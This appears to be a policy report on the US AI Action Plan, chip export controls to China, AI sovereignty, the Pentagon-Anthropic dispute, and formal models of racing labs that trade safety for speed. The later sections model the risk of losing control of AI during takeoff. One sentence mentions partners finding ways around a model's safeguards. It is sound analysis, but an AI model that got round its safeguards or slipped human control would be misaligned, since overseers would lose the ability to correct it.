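The White House's July 2025 action plan leaves private companies to build AI and makes the government responsible for removing obstacles for them. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three parts: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It recommends exempting many data centres from lengthy environmental review, opening federal land to them and keeping old power stations running. It also supports open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global standards and that the leading ones should reflect American values.

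The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public records on 27 August 2026. The administration had completed an administrative step for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and public records had too little information to judge the other 33. Each recommendation counts equally, whether it involves a new guideline or a new power line. Agencies had made the most progress on tasks they could finish by publishing a document.

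On infrastructure, two data centre projects had entered a federal fast track for permits. The Department of Energy had selected four federal sites and announced about $1.9 billion to improve transmission lines. Regulators had ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers. But the Wilson Center could not attribute any completed data centre, extra megawatt or shorter wait to the plan.

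Procurement had moved faster. Federal agencies could buy commercial AI through agreements negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. A government audit found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically recording what they learned from their purchases. Small start-ups still struggled to sell to the government, since a single contract can take twice as long as a fundraising round.

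The plan's export programme is meant to get other countries to build on American technology before they build on China's. Under an order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models and applications. The government can offer loans and guarantees to support the packages it selects. The International Trade Administration (2026) reported 78 applications in July, but by late August the government had not publicly named a winner.

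So far, the plan has contributed little to the speed of American AI development. The big data centre owners raised their planned spending by 80 percent in the same period, mostly with private money. The government's decisions about chips have had more visible effects.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The first broad US export controls came on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The chip limits depended on both a chip's speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that calculated just as fast but had slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

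A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that the new rules kept the licence requirements for China, adjusted the technical limits and covered more countries. In December 2024 the bureau added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, to the controls.

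In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, the bureau published its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Policy on China changed direction several times that year. In April the administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In September the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that extension until 9 November 2026.

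The largest relaxation took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had reviewed exports of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial, which means that they normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One limit is on memory speed. The other is on total processing performance, or TPP, which is

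TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so export license applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to travel to China through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

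In July a senior US official told Congress that chip exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, Chinese restrictions were the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for what was thought to be up to 100,000 H200s, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

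Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, for instance by renting them in Malaysia and sending training jobs there over the internet. American officials had tried to restrict purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that such purchases still needed licences. But a subsidiary could rent chips from a Malaysian company instead of buying them.

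A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses such rentals. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which is only about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

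The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It is odd for the responsible agency to point this out, and it is consistent with other signs that American officials disagree about how much to sell.

### How many chips get through anyway

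In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia had grown by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

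Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. A server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China.

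The prices are more suspicious, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones. This is good evidence of large-scale diversion, but it doesn't establish the full 1.5 gigawatts. The public data indicate at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.5 gigawatts of data centres would cost $57 billion, most of it for servers. The rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate depends on earlier years and on private data that the analysts' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers.

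The legal position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| How a Chinese company might get compute | American rule |
|---|---|
| Import the newest Nvidia chips | Presumption of denial |
| Import H200s | Case-by-case licence, though Nvidia has stopped shipping and Beijing limits imports |
| Buy chips for a subsidiary abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Rent chips in a third country | The exporter needs a licence if the data centre supplies more than about 760 H200s' worth |
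| Build a data centre in the United States and use it from China | Legal, according to Nanos and colleagues |
| Buy Chinese chips | No restriction on the buyer, but the makers face limits on equipment and memory |

### Chinese plans

China's 2017 plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020 the country was to keep pace with the leaders and have a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to achieve major breakthroughs and expand that industry to 400 billion yuan. Five years before the American chip controls, the plan already gave the market the leading role and listed open-source development among its basic principles.

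The AI+ Initiative (or "AI Plus"), which China's State Council set out in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, although it doesn't precisely define the adoption rate. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this policy. In its proposals for that plan, the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies and listed integrated circuits first.

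China has good economic reasons to concentrate on using AI in industry. It makes well over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and its workforce is shrinking. A model that reduces defects across thousands of factories can be worth more to China than a slightly better chatbot. Such a model also needs far less compute than trying to build the world's best model, although serving hundreds of millions of daily AI users would eventually take a great deal.

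Domestic chips protect China from changes in American export policy. The policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025, and a company planning a data centre for five years can't rely on an export licence that may not last a year. Beijing therefore creates demand for Chinese chips as well as paying for factories. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which consume more power for the same work.

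Open-weight models suit a country that is short of chips, since foreign customers can run them on their own hardware. They also make distrust of China less of an obstacle, because a German company can use Qwen without sending its data there. DeepSeek and Alibaba had commercial reasons to publish their weights, so the state need not have planned this. Officials readily supported the releases because the results matched what the government already wanted.

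### Whether chip controls slow China or make it self-reliant

Critics of the controls say they backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won from Nvidia. Supporters reply that compute is the one thing Chinese developers can't copy. Good evidence supports both arguments, partly because the first concerns Chinese chipmakers' sales and the second concerns Chinese developers' access to compute.

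The strongest evidence that export controls slow Chinese AI concerns the amount of compute Chinese companies have. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, and an H200 calculates at the same speed. Reuters found that several of China's largest internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. On those alone, the same run would take more than nine months. The companies also have other chips, but they wanted many more H200s than they received. Smuggling is further evidence of a shortage, because buyers would have little reason to take legal risks and pay middlemen if there were a good domestic substitute.

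Chinese chips' share of the home market has risen to nearly 41 percent, and James thinks that the H200 arrived too late to win the market back. The rise is the usual evidence for self-reliance, but domestic chips can gain share while China gets less compute overall. Suppose China would have bought 90 units of compute from Nvidia and 10 from domestic makers. The controls cut Nvidia's sales to 30 units, and domestic makers raise theirs to 21. The Chinese share is now 41 percent and domestic output has doubled, but China has 51 units instead of 100. Replacing all the lost imports would take 70 units of domestic output, or about three more years of growth at 50 percent a year, and demand would have grown by then as well.

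Better evidence comes from what happened when Washington relaxed the rules in 2026. Chinese companies tried to buy H200s, but their government held them back, accepting less compute now to protect the market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. If selling chips weakened China's push to make its own, as David Sacks had argued, China should have bought them eagerly. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could, if properly connected, finish that training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five days.

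Beijing's refusal weakens the case for selling, since being allowed to buy chips no longer makes China dependent on them. But China had wanted its own chip industry for years before 2022 and created its first national chip fund in 2014, so the refusal doesn't show that the controls caused the drive for self-reliance. As Kyle Chan argues, the controls probably made the effort larger and more urgent. Lifting them didn't reverse this, because China has lost access once and will plan for losing it again.

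The effect also depends on what the controls cover. Banning finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while banning chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limits what Huawei can make for them and so slows China's self-reliance. Combining the two bans makes more sense than banning chips alone, provided that American allies who make similar machines cooperate.

Chinese models are weaker evidence for either side than they seem, because their developers also used smuggled and rented chips and learned from the outputs of American models. Some people take Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within about two months of the best closed models, as proof that the controls have failed. But if the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is even half right, nobody has yet seen how China performs under controls that work. The November 2026 rule may provide a better test, though its effect on new models will take months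 to appear.

The evidence so far suggests that the export controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have had, and that domestic chips have not made up the difference. The controls have also sped up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that may one day compete with Nvidia abroad. Whether this trade-off benefits the United States depends on its goal. Delaying China by even a year or two could be very valuable if superintelligence is a few years away, but a strong Chinese rival is a serious drawback if the aim is to sell technology to the world for decades.

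### Other countries and AI sovereignty

Governments that can't lead in AI worry about depending on countries that do. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use and control AI without another state's permission. It comes in degrees, from keeping data at home to owning the data centre, running a model whose weights the government holds, and making the chips, with each step costing more than the one before. Even the United States relies on Taiwan's TSMC for chips.

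- The European Union supports "AI factories", centres attached to public supercomputers where companies and researchers can develop models. According to CADE's *EU Commission reports progress on AI Continent Action Plan after first year*, investment in computing capacity has increased. Money is less certain at national level. OECD's *Tracking Europe’s progress on AI* finds that 24 of the 27 member states have AI strategies but fewer than half have dedicated budgets for them. Europe's strongest asset is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips.
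- Britain had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its own plan by January 2026, by the UK government's count. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists five zones for data centres and £68 billion of pledged investment. It reports that computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) in a year and sets a target of 420 by 2030. A single machine in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips provides roughly 21 exaflops, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would amount to more than a hundred such machines.
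- The Gulf states have money, land and energy, but they need American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.
- India subsidises access. Its national AI programme has offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 GPUs at around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

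American officials present their country's AI exports as an answer to worries about dependence. In an International Trade Administration announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, offers the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". A buyer would get data centres on its own soil, but the American government could still restrict later chip shipments. In November 2026, for example, Malaysian and Brazilian companies suddenly needed licences that many American-owned companies operating in those countries did not.

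Closed models carry a similar risk. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily limited foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model in June 2026, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The administration may have had good security reasons, but a foreign company that relied on the model could not appeal to its own government. Open-weight models avoid this problem, which makes China's attractive even to governments that distrust China. But running them still requires chips, and American companies design most of the best ones.

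### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and Anthropic disagreed about who sets the limits on military use of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage.

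Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

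The government's position has some merit. Generals don't want a supplier to object to an operation during a war, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. Anthropic's reply is also reasonable, because a company that knows its model's weaknesses may see dangers that a customer doesn't, and businesses can normally decline work. But the designation goes well beyond choosing another supplier, because it discourages the use of one of the country's best models while the action plan calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. The Pentagon could more easily do without Anthropic because it had also signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025.

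Other American companies disagree with their government and with each other. Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, while Amodei wants strict chip controls. He also considers open models inherently unsafe, but the action plan promotes them and Nvidia leads an alliance of companies that supports them. Chinese companies have similar conflicts with their government. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance needed the compute and had American permission to buy H200s, but Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

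## How models of a race connect speed with safety

Companies and governments have strong reasons to hurry, but hurrying doesn't necessarily make their AI less safe. A company could speed up by buying more chips and leave its testing unchanged. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models of a race in which the competitors choose how careful to be. These models can't predict what OpenAI or Alibaba will do, but they show which assumptions lead competitors to take less care. Anyone who doubts that conclusion can see which assumption to dispute.

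### A race in which care costs speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, because careful work slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

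Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Suppose there are *n* teams, all at safety level *s*, and one of them becomes slightly less careful.

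- For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The gain is *se*/μ.
- The team's carelessness makes a disaster more likely only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The loss is 1/*n*.

The team stops reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, so its safety level is *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1. More enmity lowers safety. More rivals also lower it, because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so its own carelessness seldom matters. A higher μ raises safety, because ability then largely decides who wins and a team gains little by taking risks.

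If a team knows only its own ability, it takes risks when it is weak and can be careful when it is strong. If all abilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With μ = 4 and *e* = 1, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 20% |
| Its own ability | 8% | 33% |
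| Everyone's ability | 23% | 45% |

In both columns, a disaster is more likely when teams know everyone's ability than when they know only their own. If teams know only their own ability, the weak ones are careless, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is rare. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often.

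There are exceptions. When enmity is low and ability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own ability, because the strongest of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, for instance, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

This model assumes a trade-off between safety and speed, so it can't show that one exists. It also assumes that the teams choose only once and that a disaster hurts them all equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) draws attention to the last assumption, which follows from giving every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. If a disaster hurt the team that caused it more than the others, teams would be more careful than the formula suggests.

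Enmity is the easiest factor to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Saying that a democratic AI must arrive before an authoritarian one increases enmity, because it implies to developers that *e* is close to 1.

### Whether rivals should know each other's abilities

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a different conclusion about openness. They keep most of the earlier model but drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their version two states compete, and

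chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is a state's performance minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning. If *m* is 10, the same lead gives more than 99 percent. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

If rival states learn each other's ability, both can relax when they are far apart, but both cut safety drastically when they are close. When luck plays a large part, cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states react less to a close rival and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When the race is very decisive, a tiny improvement settles it, and public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this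 switch happens when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6, at which point a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. The two models give different results on openness because they make different assumptions about how surely a small lead brings victory.

A lead of a few months has not been decisive in the AI market so far, which suggests that decisiveness (*m*) is low and favours openness. Someone who expects automated research to turn a small lead into a permanent one would put *m* much higher, and would have reason to worry about public comparisons just before that point. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy about progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

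Safety depends on hostility as well as information. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models states in a technology race, and finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model also implies that a wider gap between the states lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Holding a rival back may therefore make the race safer or lead the rival to take more risks.

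Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with historical examples. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals, who did not know how close it was, did not rush to match it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be only four months behind, hurried its own satellite programme. They use the missile gap as an example of a state wrongly thinking it is far behind. The examples fit the theory, but there is only roughly one for each combination of gap and secrecy, and they are much better evidence of how fast states moved than of how careful they were.

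The atomic bomb fits the model more closely because it involved safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission, which fits a race in which nobody knew what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible, and the Americans greatly increased their spending. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted time for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some were still worried when the first test went ahead. The case supports the model only modestly, because wartime urgency would probably have had much the same effect even if the physics had remained uncertain.

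Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by running a dangerous test before the winner finishes. Both states then become less careful, because each state's caution still protects everyone but has less effect on the total danger, while the reward for winning is unchanged. This version suits AI better than one in which only the winner's safety counts, since a developer in third place can also lose control of a model.

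### Shared danger and the prize for arriving early

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much faster competing AI labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among research to make models more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, so a lab decides only how to split the rest between capability research and customers.

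The danger in the model is losing control of AI. This risk rises as AI systems become more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months with dangerous systems. With Gan's baseline numbers, the added safety knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure.

To compare the two, Gan adds up the danger in every month to get a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.39 means 75 percent. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers *H*. A lab's hurdle is the smallest value that will make it wait that month. A lab with a hurdle of 0.08 won't wait a month to lower *H* by 0.07.

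Two factors raise the hurdle. First, each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all of them, so much of the harm from one lab's haste falls on its rivals. Second, whichever lab wins commercial leadership receives an extra gain, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning.

Suppose one of *N* equal labs considers waiting a month while the others carry on.

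1. Its income arrives a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate *r*.
2. Its chance of the prize falls. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), so κ measures how much timing matters. If the prize makes up a share π of the industry's total value, the delay costs the lab κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
3. In return, only its own models become safer, and they account for one *N*th of the industry's danger. The benefit is the value of a month divided by *N*.

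Multiplying everything by *N* shows that the lab waits only if

value of a month ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, all of them wait together. The whole industry's danger falls, and nobody's chance of the prize changes. The condition is then

value of a month ≥ *r*.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle is then 3 × 0.25 percent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent, of which the prize contributes 7.5 percentage points. The hurdle under a common rule is 0.25 percent, so the racing hurdle is 33 times as high. With this κ, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, so the contest is far from winner-takes-all.

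| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

One lab can't achieve much by itself. If one of the three adopts the research share of the common rule, its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Gan is sceptical of the White House accord of September 2026 partly because it doesn't limit speed.

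Requiring more safety research also helps less than it might. If every lab must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5, racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If it produces knowledge 25 percent faster, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the labs' old pace, but they speed up because the danger is lower, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

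### What Gan's numbers depend on

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to this model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes them as an illustrative scenario. The model's results are the comparisons, such as 69 months under a common rule.

The strength of the contest, κ, is also partly an assumption, and nobody has measured it. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research and calculated that a month's delay was then worth 8.3 percent. Delayed income and shared danger explain a value of only 0.75 percent, so Gan chose κ to make up the difference. If κ were half as large, racing labs would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as large, they would put in 95 percent and the risk would be 81 percent.

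It is even harder to say how much of the risk comes from the prize. Replacing the race with a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 points, from 75 to 6 percent. If Gan first removes the contest for the prize, the risk falls to 12 percent, so the contest accounts for 91 percent of the drop. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the drop. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize, were three times as large. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders, but neither order is the correct one.

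If the chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in catastrophe is lower, at 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on the order in which the factors are counted. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because impatience and shared danger alone would make labs race faster. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they don't cover a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for this model should be higher. Still, a reader who accepts the surveys can't assume that the prize explains most of the haste.

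The common rule is also more extreme than it sounds, because it nearly stops capability research, cutting it to 0.06 percent of compute. The labs finish within six years only because the model assumes that their compute doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times their original compute, and 0.06 percent of that is more than all the compute they started with. A rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months is easier to imagine, and it lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

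The most important omission in Gan's model is customers. The labs' aims don't include income from customers during takeoff. When four labs race, they put 95 percent of their compute into research and 5 percent into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't do this, because they need the revenue. Gan includes services to customers in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, but there a regulator chooses the pace instead of competing labs.

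These weaknesses affect the size of the results more than their direction. As long as delay makes AI safer and each lab can improve its position by arriving early, labs will go faster than they would if they chose their speed together, though how much faster depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

### Why publishing everything would slow the labs

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, the labs would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. They would all be working from the same frontier, so a lab that did more research would bring the end of takeoff closer for everyone without improving its own chance of winning the prize.

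Publication also removes the problem of shared danger. When findings are private, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its part of the danger. If findings are public, the lab's extra work moves the common frontier only one *N*th as far as it would have moved the lab's own. The lab's benefit shrinks by the same factor as the danger, so it weighs the two as the whole industry would.

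Actual open releases differ from this ideal in ways that restore the race.

- A developer usually publishes a model some time after finishing it, and keeps its head start until then.
- It can keep its best methods private even if it publishes the model's weights.
- Foreign rivals can read publications too, and Gan's model includes only domestic labs.

DeepSeek or Moonshot can therefore publish weights and still be racing. Gan's model also includes only the risk that developers lose control of AI. A full comparison would have to include the risk that publishing a very capable model could help criminals or terrorists.

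### The number of competitors

In most of these models, more competitors mean more risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

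Their model also has a critical number of firms, beyond which they become so careless that each expects to lose from reaching AGI rather than gain. Yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well stay and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds everyone would let them slow down, which they can't safely do alone. But companies that already lead can also want regulation because it keeps others out, and the model offers no way to tell the two motives apart.

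Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number of firms. When there are fewer firms than this, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms that expect to gain from AGI want it to work and spend part of the extra money on safety. When there are more, extra resources increase the risk. Limits on compute may therefore help in a crowded market and do harm in one with two or three firms.

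The effect of adding competitors varies more in other models. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams can reduce the risk when information is private and teams are strong. Gan's results also depend on how the danger is divided among labs. The figures for two, three and four labs assume that the number of labs does not change the industry's total danger at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may do less research when a fourth or fifth competitor enters, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

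Merging the leading companies looks attractive in these models, but the models leave out what governments usually fear about monopolies, such as high prices and political power. A single developer could also make a mistake that rivals might have noticed. A count of competitors should include only companies close enough to win, rather than every company that sells AI, because a start-up two years behind with a hundredth of the compute gives the leaders little reason to hurry. By that standard, the race to AGI probably has between three and six competitors.

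### When a company deploys AI that it expects to do harm

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revises a model from December 2025 and reaches the bleakest conclusion. Two players can each deploy AGI, which is worth *V* if it is safe. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *q*, and otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If it is safe, the player that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

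leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*).

Suppose *V* is 6, *I* is 1, *D* is 10, *q* is one half and the follower gets nothing. The leader can expect 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the follower can expect −5. Both players lose on average, but leading is better by 2, so each tries to deploy first. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the payoffs are −8 and −10, and leading is still better by 2. The leader would expect to gain from deployment only if *V* were above 12, and the two players together only if *V* were above 22. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets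 worse.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and just as unsafely. That is why the follower's payoff includes the full danger. If the rival would also wait, holding back in this example would be worth about 0 for the time being, which is better than −3. The cancellation therefore accurately describes the last days of a race between players who no longer expect each other to wait. It is much less convincing years earlier, when developers still choose how quickly to advance. In Gan's model, a greater danger does slow labs down, because each lab's choice changes the danger.

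Players that consider themselves more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry. Suppose *q* is 0.6 if a company deploys AGI itself and 0.4 if its rival does, and *D* is 10. Deploying first then avoids an expected loss of 2. Since deployment costs 1, the company would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. It is sound for a company that really is safer than its rivals, but not every company can be. It also gives the people who most fear a catastrophe the most reason to rush.

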